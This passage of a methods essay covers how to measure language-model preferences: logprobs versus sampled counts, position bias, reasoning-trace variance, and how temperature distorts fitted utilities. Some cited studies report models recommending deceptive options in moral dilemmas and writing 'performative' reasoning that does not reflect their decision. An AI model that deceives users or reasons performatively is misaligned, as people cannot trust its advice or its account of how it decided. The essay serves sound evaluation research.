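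Saturation also makes it harder to separate a preference from position bias by counting answers. Suppose a model's preference for outcome x adds 0.3 to the log-odds of choosing x, and its bias towards "A" adds 4 when x comes first and subtracts 4 when x comes second. The model then picks x with a probability of 0.987 in one order and 0.024 in the other. If a researcher samples ten answers in each order, all twenty will be "A" about two times in three, and the model will appear to have only position bias. With logprobs, the researcher can average the two log-odds, 4.3 and −3.7, to recover the 0.3, which corresponds to a choice probability of 0.57. To match an older dataset built from counts, however, the researcher should average the two probabilities, which gives 0.505.

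Logprobs also vary when the same query is repeated. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks and found that the logprobs fluctuated around an average. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured such variation in four open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and found that it was significant for token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1. A researcher can reduce this noise by averaging over a few repeated queries.

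More repetition will not help if the provider changes the model, because counts collected over several weeks could mix answers from two versions. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and detected likely changes at several companies, including nine across the 14 endpoints run by the provider Fireworks.

### Why repeated calls at temperature 0 add little

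At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the token with the highest logit instead of sampling. A model with p = 0.55 at a temperature of 1 will therefore answer "A" 20 times out of 20, and so will a model with p = 0.999. The standard error formula no longer applies, since 20 copies of one answer carry about as much information as one. If the researcher asks in both orders, the pooled estimate can take essentially only three values: 0, 0.5 and 1.

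In practice, repeated calls at temperature 0 sometimes give different results. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions can change between calls. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by He and Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a provider's server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the hardware groups its calculations. The same batch would give the same result each time, but a request may be in a different batch on every call. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because no random draw is involved.

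These small numerical differences can change the answer only when the two logits are almost equal. If a researcher gets 12 "A"s and 8 "B"s at temperature 0, the split shows that the model was close to a tie and that conditions on the server varied. It does not show that the model prefers "A" with a probability of 0.6. The calls are also not independent, since requests sent at the same moment may share a batch.

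The choice between temperature 0 and sampling affects published results about values. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave models questions from the World Values Survey in three languages and compared their answers with those of people in five countries. The similarity between models and people depended significantly on whether the models output the most likely token or sampled.

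### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Logprobs and counts are equivalent for the first token. Researchers usually care about the answer a model gives in its whole reply, which can differ considerably from the answer indicated by the first token.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first-token answers with written answers in six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used 414 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with its options in ten different orders. For every question, they recorded which option letter was most probable as the first token. They then let the model write a full reply at temperature 0 and used a trained classifier to identify its answer. The two answers differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) and in 13.3% for the largest (70 billion).

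On MMLU, the academic exam, the mismatch ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B to 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2. That Llama 2 model scored 41.0% when graded on its replies and 34.9% when graded on its first-token probabilities.

The discarded tokens explain why these results don't contradict the equivalence. At temperature 0, a model whose most likely first token is "C" will begin its reply with "C". The written answer can differ from the highest-ranked letter only if the model begins with some other token or continues after the letter in a way that changes its meaning. In the first case, the researcher has ranked letters at a point where the model was about to write something else. Refusals accounted for part of the mismatch, and the smallest Llama 2 refused up to 51.4% of the opinion questions, but Wang and colleagues still found a considerable number of mismatches without refusals.

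Stricter instructions generally reduced the mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers, but adding an example could increase it. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the largest Llama 2 gave "C" the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% with a strict instruction and no example. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

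A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers changed less than first-token answers when the researchers altered the prompt. This advantage disappeared for Mistral, the one model whose first tokens and written answers matched. That would be expected if first-token answers are weaker because they rely on a letter the model was not going to write.

More recent open-weight models have the same problem. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the most likely first token was a valid option letter, before and after prefilling the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:".

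| Model | MMLU, ordinary prompt | MMLU, prefilled | Social IQa, ordinary prompt | Social IQa, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 69.6% | 99.9% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 90.9% | 99.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 56.5% | 53.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 35.7% | 93.3% |

Social IQa tests reasoning about social situations. The letter probabilities can still be informative when the figure in the table is low. With the ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B began its answer with a valid letter on fewer than one in ten MMLU questions, but its most likely letter was correct 63.1% of the time, compared with 68.4% after prefilling. The ranking of the letters held most of the information even when the model was about to write something other than a letter. It is less clear whether the gaps between their probabilities are as reliable as the ranking, and utilities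 depend on those gaps.

Written answers were also more consistent than first-token probabilities in survey simulations. Ahnert and colleagues had ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families predict how people would answer political surveys. They changed the labels and order of the options and measured how consistent each model's answers were, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 when software forced the model to write one of the valid options, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own reply.

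Shen and colleagues found more mixed results for values. Neither sampled text nor token probabilities were consistently more stable when they rephrased the prompt, though in the Llama and Qwen models, sampled text was less sensitive than token probabilities to the labels and order of the options.

The most extreme failure occurred in the September 2026 study by Guo and colleagues. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. For five of the seven models in the main comparison, the most likely first token on most items was an answer letter rather than a permitted number. This happened on 98.4% of items for Qwen3-4B and 71.9% for SmolLM2. Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B often gave a space or a line break, because their chat formats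 left out the space before the answer.

In one case, the five numbers had a combined probability of about five in a trillion, yet rescaling would still have produced an ordinary-looking distribution. For three Qwen3 models, the resulting forecasts ranked correct and incorrect readers no better than chance, with an average score of 0.49 (chance is 0.5). Prefilling the start of the answer raised the score to 0.62.

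Two procedures can both give high option mass and still produce different results. Guo and colleagues also fixed the prompt by deleting the quoted instruction, which raised the median option mass of the Qwen3 models above 0.9998. Across four models, however, the forecasts ranked readers less well than after prefilling, by about 0.05. A researcher who prefills "I prefer option" for one model but not for another has asked them slightly different questions, even if both always answer with a letter.

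The ordinary forced-choice prompt is less exposed to these failures because it contains no second question and tells the model to respond with only "A" or "B". But such an instruction doesn't help every model. When Cappelletti and colleagues added a similar one, accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 70.2% for Gemma-2-9B and fell from 65.1% to 58.1% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. All of these mismatch and validity rates come from open-weight models answering other kinds of question, so they are a poor guide to how often a current closed model would depart from the format when choosing between two outcomes. A researcher can measure this by letting the model write full replies to a few hundred pairs and comparing them with the first tokens.

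## What the probability of a reasoned answer measures

A researcher can calculate the probability of a direct answer from the logits for "A" and "B". The probability of a reasoned answer also depends on which trace the model happens to write first. Suppose the model writes trace r with probability π(r), and then answers "A" with probability p(A | r). The overall probability of "A" is a sum over every trace the model could write:

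p(A) = Σr π(r) p(A | r)

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the same formula and points out that the result is not the probability that the model gives the answer without thinking. The two probabilities can differ by any amount, because a model that answers directly produces no reasoning trace.

The sum has too many terms to compute exactly. Even a trace of only 100 tokens, with two plausible options for each token, has about 10^30 versions. Researchers instead have the model reason from scratch many times and count how often it gives each letter. Each run draws a trace r with probability π(r) and then answers "A" with probability p(A | r), so the share of "A"s is an unbiased estimate of p(A), with the same sampling error as for direct answers.

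*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses different prompts to measure preferences with reasoning off and on. With reasoning off, the model has to respond with only "A" or "B". With reasoning on, the prompt tells it to take its time and finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B", and the researchers record only that last letter. Because the instruction changes along with the reasoning, some of the difference between the two sets of answers could come from the wording.

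### Why one logprob is not enough

When a model answers without reasoning first, one query with logprobs can replace hundreds of samples. After a reasoning trace r, however, the logprob of the final letter gives only p(A | r), the probability of "A" given that particular trace. Even if OpenAI returned logprobs for GPT-6 Astra, a researcher couldn't read p(A), the overall probability of "A" across possible traces, from a single query.

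In a made-up example, a model has to choose between a fall in poverty (A) and a cure for a rare disease (B), and it writes three kinds of trace.

| What the trace does | Probability of this kind of trace | Probability of "A" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts how many people benefit | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.495 |
| Dwells on how ill the patients are | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Lists pros and cons without a conclusion | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
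| All traces | 1.0 | | 0.601 |

The model answers "A" about 60% of the time, which is a mild preference. But a researcher who computes the probability of "A" from the final logprob after one reasoning trace will get 0.99 half the time, 0.02 three times in ten, and 0.5 otherwise. With the first result, the model will seem to prefer A overwhelmingly, and with the second, it will seem to prefer B about as strongly.

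The researcher can fix this by averaging the probabilities from many traces, not the log-odds. The aim here is to find how often the model picks "A", which is an average of probabilities. The three log-odds are 4.6, −3.9 and 0, and their weighted average is 1.13, which corresponds to a probability of 0.76 instead of 0.60. Averaging log-odds was the right way to remove a position bias that adds a constant to them.

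### Variance between and within traces

If "A" counts as 1 and "B" as 0, the variance of a single answer is p(A)(1 − p(A)), or 0.240 in the example. This splits into two parts:

- between traces: Σr π(r) (p(A | r) − p(A))² = 0.179
- within traces: Σr π(r) p(A | r) (1 − p(A | r)) = 0.061

About three quarters of the variance therefore comes from which trace the model writes, and the rest comes from sampling the final letter. *ODAR* (2026) divides the variability of a model's output in the same way, but it assumes rather than shows that most of the variability comes from differences between traces.

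The split determines how a researcher should use a fixed sampling budget. With n traces and m final letters drawn after each, the squared standard error of the estimate is 0.179/n + 0.061/(nm). Twenty answers drawn from 20 separate traces give a standard error of 0.11, while 20 drawn from one trace give 0.43, hardly better than the 0.49 from a single answer.

Logprobs would still help a little. Reading p(A | r) after each of 20 traces would remove the variance within traces and lower the standard error to 0.095. Matching that precision would take about 27 ordinary answers. Visible logprobs would therefore reduce the number of traces needed by about a quarter in this example, and by even less if the final letter were almost certain after each trace.

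Some evidence suggests that a finished trace often leaves little doubt about the answer. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models compare two chatbot responses, either immediately or after writing a short explanation, and measured the spread of the probabilities for the verdict. On one benchmark, the average standard deviation for GPT-4o was 0.065 without the explanation and 0.002 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.318 to 0.215. The models wrote each explanation at temperature 0, so these figures describe the spread after a single trace and leave out any disagreement between traces. A researcher who took 0.002 as the uncertainty of GPT-4o's reasoned verdicts would probably be far too confident.

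*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a study much closer to values. Open-weight models were given moral dilemmas with an honest and a deceptive option, labelled A and B. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and the user would lose a raise by correcting the manager. In a sample of traces from Google's Gemma 3 27B, the model gave its recommended option a probability above 0.9 after it finished reasoning.

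That recommendation was hard to predict from the text of the traces. Yuan and colleagues cut each trace just before the decision appeared and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, predict the outcome. It was right about 97% of the time when the decision was honest but only 53% of the time when it was deceptive, which is about chance. Many traces read like balanced lists of pros and cons. A researcher therefore can't estimate p(A | r) by reading the trace and judging which option it favors.

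### How often resampled traces disagree

The variance between traces is large only if different traces lead to different answers. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single trace is not enough to explain a reasoning model's decision, because the model could have written many others. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, read a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate, 100 times per prompt. On eight of the prompts, it chose to interview in 46% of runs on average. Macar and colleagues chose this model and these prompts because the answers varied, so the result shows that answers can vary widely between traces, but not how often they do.

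On other questions, sampling a new reasoning trace almost never changes the answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports 210 runs of an everyday question about whether to walk or drive, where the right answer was to drive. Of these runs, 200 used a temperature of 0.7 and 10 used a temperature of 0. The model chose to walk 194 times, to drive 10 times, and neither 6 times. Thinking made little difference, although nine of the ten correct answers came from runs with thinking on.

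*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares three traces for each of 60 problems at a temperature of 0.6. All three gave the same answer on 93% of problems for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on a reasoning test called ProsQA, and on 75% for Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems. Three traces are a weak test of consistency, because a model that picks one of two options 90% of the time will still give the same answer in all three 73% of the time.

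Yuan and colleagues resampled five traces per dilemma at a temperature of 1 and found that recommendations to deceive changed much more often than recommendations to be honest. They take this as a sign that deceptive answers are less stable, but the same pattern would appear whenever traces disagree and honest recommendations are more common. Traces for the same dilemma are interchangeable, so changes from honest to deceptive must be as common as changes in the other direction. If 80% of all recommendations are honest, the deceptive ones will change four times as often, whatever the reason for the disagreement. The researchers have other evidence for their view, including tests that add noise to the models' internal activations. The resampling on its own shows only that reasoned answers to the same moral dilemma differ between traces.

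*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) comes closest to separating the two parts of the variance. They studied whether four open-weight reasoning models refuse or comply with a request. For each prompt, they sampled eight reasoning traces, cut each off at several points, and sampled eight final responses from every cut. They scaled the variance so that an even split scores 1. On this scale, eight fair coin tosses would average 0.875. After only 20% of the trace, the variance among responses from the same cut was below 0.2 for all four models, roughly the level expected if 94% of those responses agreed.

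This is the variance within a partial trace. It would be just as low if four of the eight traces always led to a refusal and the other four always led to compliance, so a low variance doesn't imply that p(A) is close to 0 or 1. Another result from the same paper suggests that the prompt usually determines the decision. A simple classifier given the model's internal state at the first token of the trace predicted the final decision with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliance).

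Refusals are a special case because developers train models specifically on which requests to refuse. To study choices between outcomes, a researcher would need to use the same design on preference pairs, especially close ones.

### Forcing an answer part-way through a trace

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) investigated how early in a reasoning trace one can predict a model's final answer. If the answer is fixed before the reasoning starts, different traces should end in the same answer. They studied two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The four-option multiple-choice questions came from a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

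They predicted the final answer from partial traces in three ways:

- Forced answering cuts the trace off and prefills the start of the answer. The researchers then compute the probabilities of the four letters from the logits, as for a direct answer.
- Probes are small classifiers that the researchers trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the partial trace and says which answer the model seems to have settled on, or that it can't tell.

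On MMLU, the probes and forced answers predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning of the trace, while the monitor needed much more of the text. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. In one of these, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, but the probability didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*.

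The result was different on the harder questions in GPQA-Diamond, where accuracy started much lower and rose gradually, and the monitor kept pace with the other two methods. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's traces, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong about 40% of the time. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improved over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

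How difficult a question is also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, a probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from early in its reasoning traces, but for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the traces.

Boppana and colleagues also tested how much reasoning they could skip. When they stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident, the model kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. With an 80% threshold on GPQA-Diamond, it also kept 97% of its accuracy and used 50% fewer tokens. The abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond.

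The method also works for preferences because it predicts the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct. Some related measures only work for questions that have a correct answer. *Drop the Act* (2026), for example, defines the point of commitment as the first step at which a forced answer is correct, so its definition can't be applied to a preference such as a choice between a kayak and a car.

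The results are harder to apply to preferences. Recalling a fact explains why a model's answer stays the same from the start of its trace to the end, and finding an error in a physics solution explains why its answer changes. Neither explanation applies to a preference. Nobody has shown that lopsided pairs behave like MMLU questions or that close pairs behave like GPQA-Diamond questions. On a close pair, a trace might push the model toward one option without adding any information. *Reasoning Theater* also follows each trace only to its own ending, so it can't show whether a second trace would have ended with a different answer.

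Two studies used forced answers on questions that the model can't just recall or work out. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the answer a model gave before any reasoning matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of forecasting questions. Reasoning mainly made the leading candidate more probable. Yuan and colleagues took moral dilemmas where reasoning had changed the model's choice and forced an answer after every sentence of the trace. Even in these cases, the models reached their final decision long before they stopped writing. The instruction to reason often changed the forced answer before the model had written anything, which makes the differences in wording between direct and reasoned prompts more worrying.

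Forced answers do not track p(A), however, because they cut the reasoning short. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) instead sampled 16 continuations from each of many points along a trace and counted the answers. The share of continuations that answer A, measured before the first token of the trace, estimates p(A). In the poverty example, this share would start near 0.60 and end near 0.99, 0.02 or 0.50, depending on the trace. A forced answer at the same starting point is essentially a direct answer, and its probability of being A could be 0.60, 0.90 or 0.20.

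### When the model decides whether to reason

With adaptive thinking on, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models can skip the trace on questions that seem easy. A skipped trace is just one more term in the sum, an empty trace with its own probability. If the model reasons with probability w, answers "A" with probability d when it doesn't reason and with probability q when it does, then:

p(A) = (1 − w) d + w q

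Suppose a model chooses an option with probability d = 0.9 when it answers directly and q = 0.6 when it reasons first. If it reasons half the time (w = 0.5), the researcher will record 0.75, which is not the probability for either kind of answer. Raising the effort setting could increase w and move the result towards 0.6, even if d and q stayed the same.

Correcting for this would be easier if w were the same for every pair, but it probably isn't. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 wrote longer reasoning traces on questions where people's judgments were more uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.50. If adaptive models follow the same pattern, they will answer directly on pairs where one option is clearly preferred and reason about close ones, and a researcher who fits one utility scale to all the pairs will be mixing direct answers with reasoned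 ones.

Reasoning about some pairs but not others can make consistent preferences look inconsistent. Suppose a language model answering directly picks x over y with probability 0.70, and y over z with the same probability. Log-odds add under the Bradley–Terry model, so the language model should pick x over z with probability 0.84. Now suppose it reasons only about the two close pairs, which doubles their log-odds and raises each probability to 0.84. A scale fitted to those two pairs predicts 0.97 for x over z, but the language model still answers that pair directly and picks x with probability 0.84. No set of utilities fits all three probabilities, even though the language model still ranks x above y and y above z.

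The average number of reasoning tokens is a poor measure of how often a model reasons before answering. In a comparison of five models, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that in thinking mode Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call and Qwen3.5 used 2,639. An average of 33 could come from a sentence or two on every call, or from 330 tokens on one call in ten and none on the rest.

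Researchers should therefore save the number of reasoning tokens for every answer. For a single prompt, they can then count the answers with and without reasoning separately and estimate d and q. They should not compare the two groups pooled across all pairs, because the group with reasoning would contain more of the difficult pairs. The split between the groups is also not always clear. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 may write a short trace for a problem on one run and a long one on the next, while trace length is more stable for the reasoning models QwQ and Qwen3.

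### Temperature acts on the whole trace

For a direct answer, temperature has a simple effect. Halving it doubles the log-odds, so a probability of 0.601 becomes 0.694. For a reasoned answer, temperature affects every token of the trace as well as the final letter, and both parts of the formula change:

pT(A) = Σr πT(r) pT(A | r)

Suppose a researcher could halve the temperature for only the final letter in the poverty example. The probabilities of "A" after the three kinds of trace would change from 0.99, 0.02 and 0.5 to 0.9999, 0.0004 and 0.5. Overall, p(A) would fall only from 0.601 to 0.600, because the letter was already nearly certain after the first two kinds of trace.

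Most of the effect must come from changes in the mix of traces, and those changes depend on where the traces diverge. If a single early token decided which kind of trace the model wrote, halving the temperature would change the weights from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, and p(A) would rise to 0.71. In a real trace, hundreds of tokens may influence which kind the model writes, and no formula predicts the new weights from the old ones.

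Changing the temperature can even reverse a preference. Suppose a reasoning trace can open in three ways. The first has probability 0.4 and always leads to "B", while the other two have probability 0.3 each and always lead to "A". At a temperature of 1, the model answers "A" 60% of the time. This falls to 53% at 0.5 and 39% at 0.25. At 0 the model always answers "B", because the first opening is the most likely. This reversal can't happen in a direct choice between two tokens, where lowering the temperature always makes the more likely token even more likely.

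Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested open-weight models on maths and science questions at different temperatures. At higher temperatures, the models spread their probability over more answers and settled on one later in the reasoning trace, but the effect on accuracy varied by model. The models were mostly small and older, and the questions had correct answers, so the size of temperature's effects may not carry over to a current model's preferences.

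Mazeika and colleagues sampled their chat models at a temperature of 1, the default for OpenAI's reasoning models, but using the same temperature does not make the two sets of answers comparable.

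## How temperature changes the fitted utilities

Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of a direct answer. A model that picked outcome x over outcome y with probability 0.70 will now pick it with probability 0.845. The logits and the model's preference have not changed, but the utilities of x and y fitted to the new answers will be about twice as far apart.

### Utility and noise

In economic terms, a lower temperature means less noise. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that sampling a token is mathematically the same as a standard model of human choice, in which a person adds a random amount to the utility of each option and picks the highest total. For a language model, the total for token i is:

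zi + T εi

Here zi is the logit, T is the temperature, and εi is a random draw from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution). Buchanan and Foster then assume that the logit is a multiple κ of some underlying value V, plus a constant that is the same for every option. The log-odds of choosing A over B are then:

(κ/T) (VA − VB)

We can estimate the ratio κ/T from sampled choices, but not κ and T separately. A model that chooses very decisively may have large gaps between its logits, or it may be running at a low temperature.

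Buchanan and Foster estimated κ for twelve models by having them choose between investment portfolios. They assumed the value of a portfolio is its expected return minus β times a measure of its risk, so β describes how much the model dislikes risk. All twelve models ran without reasoning at temperature 1, yet κ ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B, a factor of 38. The estimates of β varied by a factor of only about four.

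Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had nearly the same attitude to risk, with β at 0.009 and 0.008, but κ was more than six times as large for Gemma 2. If one portfolio is worth five points more than another on the common value scale, Llama picks it 55% of the time and Gemma 2 78% of the time. Someone who saw only those percentages might mistake the gap in κ for a large difference in the models' values.

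### The Swait and Louviere test

Marketing researchers had the same problem with human choices. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, pointed out that the scale of utility in a logit model is inversely related to the variance of the noise. If two groups of people have identical preferences but one chooses more erratically, its estimated coefficients will all be smaller. Researchers therefore can't compare coefficients from two datasets without accounting for differences in scale.

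*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes some researchers' argument that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes is a difference in scale, meaning that some people choose more randomly than others.

Swait and Louviere proposed a test that separates the two explanations. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?*, set out its steps:

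1. Fit a separate model to each dataset and add up the two log-likelihoods, which measure how well the models fit. Call the sum L1.
2. Fit one model to both datasets with the same coefficients, but multiply all the coefficients for the second dataset by a single number μ. Choose the μ that gives the best fit, and call the log-likelihood L2.
3. Compare −2(L2 − L1) with a chi-squared distribution. A large value means that stretching one set of coefficients can't turn it into the other, so the preferences differ.
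4. If the preferences don't differ significantly, fit the shared model again with μ fixed at 1, and call the log-likelihood L3. A large value of −2(L3 − L2) means that the scales differ.

Jin and colleagues asked 230 people in Beijing to choose between a private car, a taxi, public transport and vehicle sharing, using four question formats. The format had no statistically significant effect on the coefficients.

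The fourth step makes sense only if the third finds no difference in preferences. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* applied the test to choices by people in South Africa and Zimbabwe. Preferences differed by country (χ² = 44.47, p < 0.01), so the researchers could not test for a difference in scale and analyzed the countries separately.

The test can also be applied to language models. With 500 outcomes, each separate Bradley–Terry fit has 499 free utilities, because one utility serves as the zero point. Two separate fits have 998 parameters and the shared fit has 500, including μ, which leaves 498 degrees of freedom for comparing preferences. If a researcher runs one language model without position bias at temperatures of 1 and 0.5, the test should show equal preferences and a μ of about 2.

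A researcher should look at the size of any difference as well as its statistical significance. With 179,000 answers per model, as in the 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues, even a trivial departure from a common scale could be significant.

### What survives a change of scale

If a lower temperature multiplies every utility difference by the same number, many comparisons are unaffected.

| Statistic | Effect of halving the temperature |
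|---|---|
| Rank order of the outcomes | None |
| Ratio of two utility differences | None |
| Exchange rate between two goods | None |
| Correlation between two models' utilities | None |
| Utility gap between two outcomes | Doubles |
| Average decisiveness | Rises |
| Rate of cycles among sampled answers | Falls |

Exchange rates are the least obvious case. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different quantities of a good, such as lives saved in a particular country, and fitted a curve to the utilities. For N units of good X, the curve is:

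U = aX ln N + cX

M units of good Y are worth as much as N units of X when aY ln M + cY = aX ln N + cX. Solving for M gives:

M = exp((aX ln N + cX − cY) / aY)

Doubling every utility doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so M stays the same. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change M either, because the constant cancels in cX − cY.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded from such curves that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To see how temperature would affect this number, suppose that a is 0.5 for both countries and c is 1.15 higher for Japan. The exchange rate is then exp(1.15/0.5), or about 10. Halving the temperature doubles both values, so the rate is exp(2.30/1.0), which is still about 10. A uniform change of scale therefore would not explain an error in the result.

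Measures of coherence are more sensitive to temperature. Suppose a model picks x over y with probability 0.70, y over z with probability 0.70, and x over z with probability 0.845. If a researcher samples one answer for each pair, the three answers form a cycle 15% of the time. Halving the temperature cuts this to 5%. The model will look more decisive and more consistent, although its logits haven't changed.

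Mazeika and colleagues argued that the utilities of capable models converge, using two measures that respond differently to the scale of the utilities. Multiplying all of a model's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change their cosine similarity to another model's utilities. It can change the standard deviation of utilities across similar models, unless the researchers first put every model's utilities on the same scale.

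The invariance is exact only in a Bradley–Terry fit, which measures utility differences in log-odds. The Thurstonian model uses a normal curve, so halving the temperature stretches its utility gaps unevenly. The gap for a probability of 0.70 grows by a factor of 1.94, while the gap for 0.95 grows by a factor of 1.69. This distorts the scale slightly, and averaging over presentation orders can distort it much more.

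### How averaging over orders breaks the common scale

Researchers usually ask about each pair in both orders and average the two choice probabilities. Let d be the true log-odds difference between two outcomes at a temperature of 1, and let b be the position bias, which raises the log-odds of whichever outcome comes first. The log-odds of picking the better outcome are (d + b)/T when it comes first and (d − b)/T when it comes second. The averaged probability is:

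p̄ = ½ [1/(1 + e^(−(d+b)/T)) + 1/(1 + e^(−(d−b)/T))]

Lowering the temperature can now push p̄ in either direction.

| d | b | p̄ at T = 1 | p̄ at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.553 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.871 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the bias is stronger than the preference. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the better outcome 92% of the time when it comes first and 18% of the time when it comes second. At 0.5, it does so 99% and 5% of the time. The second figure falls by more than the first rises, so their average drops from 55% to 52%, and a real preference looks more like indifference. In the second row, the preference is stronger than the bias, and the average rises much as it would without any bias.

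As the temperature approaches 0, every pair with d smaller than b approaches an even split, and every pair with d larger than b approaches unanimity. The fitted utilities of close outcomes converge, while the gaps between outcomes that are further apart keep growing.

*DIAL* (2026), which studies language models as judges of other models' answers, derives the size of this effect. Let p be the probability of picking the better outcome without position bias. Then:

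p̄ − ½ = (p − ½) (1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²)

where u = 2p − 1 and t = tanh(b/2T). The fraction is always below 1 when there is a bias, so averaging pulls every preference towards an even split. It also depends on u, which differs from pair to pair, so no single correction factor works for all of them. *OSCAR* (2026), another study of model judges, finds that averaging removes the direction of the bias but leaves the judge looking less sensitive to differences in quality than it is.

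This table uses a position bias of 2 to show how far apart the corrections can be. Without the bias, the log-odds would be d at a temperature of 1 and 2d at a temperature of 0.5.

| True d | Log-odds of p̄ at T = 1 | Log-odds of p̄ at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 4.70 |

A utility difference of 4 should look 4 times as large as a difference of 1. After averaging, it looks 6 times as large at a temperature of 1 and 20 times as large at 0.5, so ratios of utility differences are no longer comparable across temperatures.

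The fitted utilities also depend on which pairs the researcher asked about. Suppose two outcomes are 4 apart in utility, with seven other outcomes evenly spaced between them. If the researcher compares only neighbors, the eight gaps add up to 1.7 at a temperature of 1 and 0.65 at 0.5, so the two outcomes seem to move closer together when the temperature falls. If the researcher compares the two outcomes directly instead, the gap grows from 2.7 to 4.7. *DIAL* proves that, in general, no set of Bradley–Terry utilities exactly reproduces the averaged probabilities. The selection algorithm that Mazeika and colleagues used favors close pairs, where the distortion is worst.

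Exchange rates can become very inaccurate. Suppose that ten times as much of a good adds 2 to the log-odds, and that equal quantities of two goods differ by 4. The true exchange rate is 100 to 1, but a researcher who calculated it from the averaged log-odds of those two comparisons would get about 400 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and 19,000 to 1 at 0.5. The calculated rate can also be too low. If ten times as much adds 4 and the goods differ by 1, the true rate is 1.8 to 1, but the researcher would get 1.5 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and 1.1 to 1 at 0.5.

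A more direct measurement avoids this problem. If the researcher offers 100 units of the lesser good against one unit of the better good, d is 0, so the averaged probability is 0.5 at any temperature and with any bias. Exchange rates are therefore most reliable when they come from comparisons near the point of indifference, though a very strong bias can make that point hard to find by sampling.

The problem is small when the bias is weak. With b = 0.5, the ratio that should be 4 comes out as 4.1 at temperature 1 and 4.5 at temperature 0.5. *DIAL* likewise notes that averaging can behave almost like a uniform rescaling over the range of differences in a dataset.

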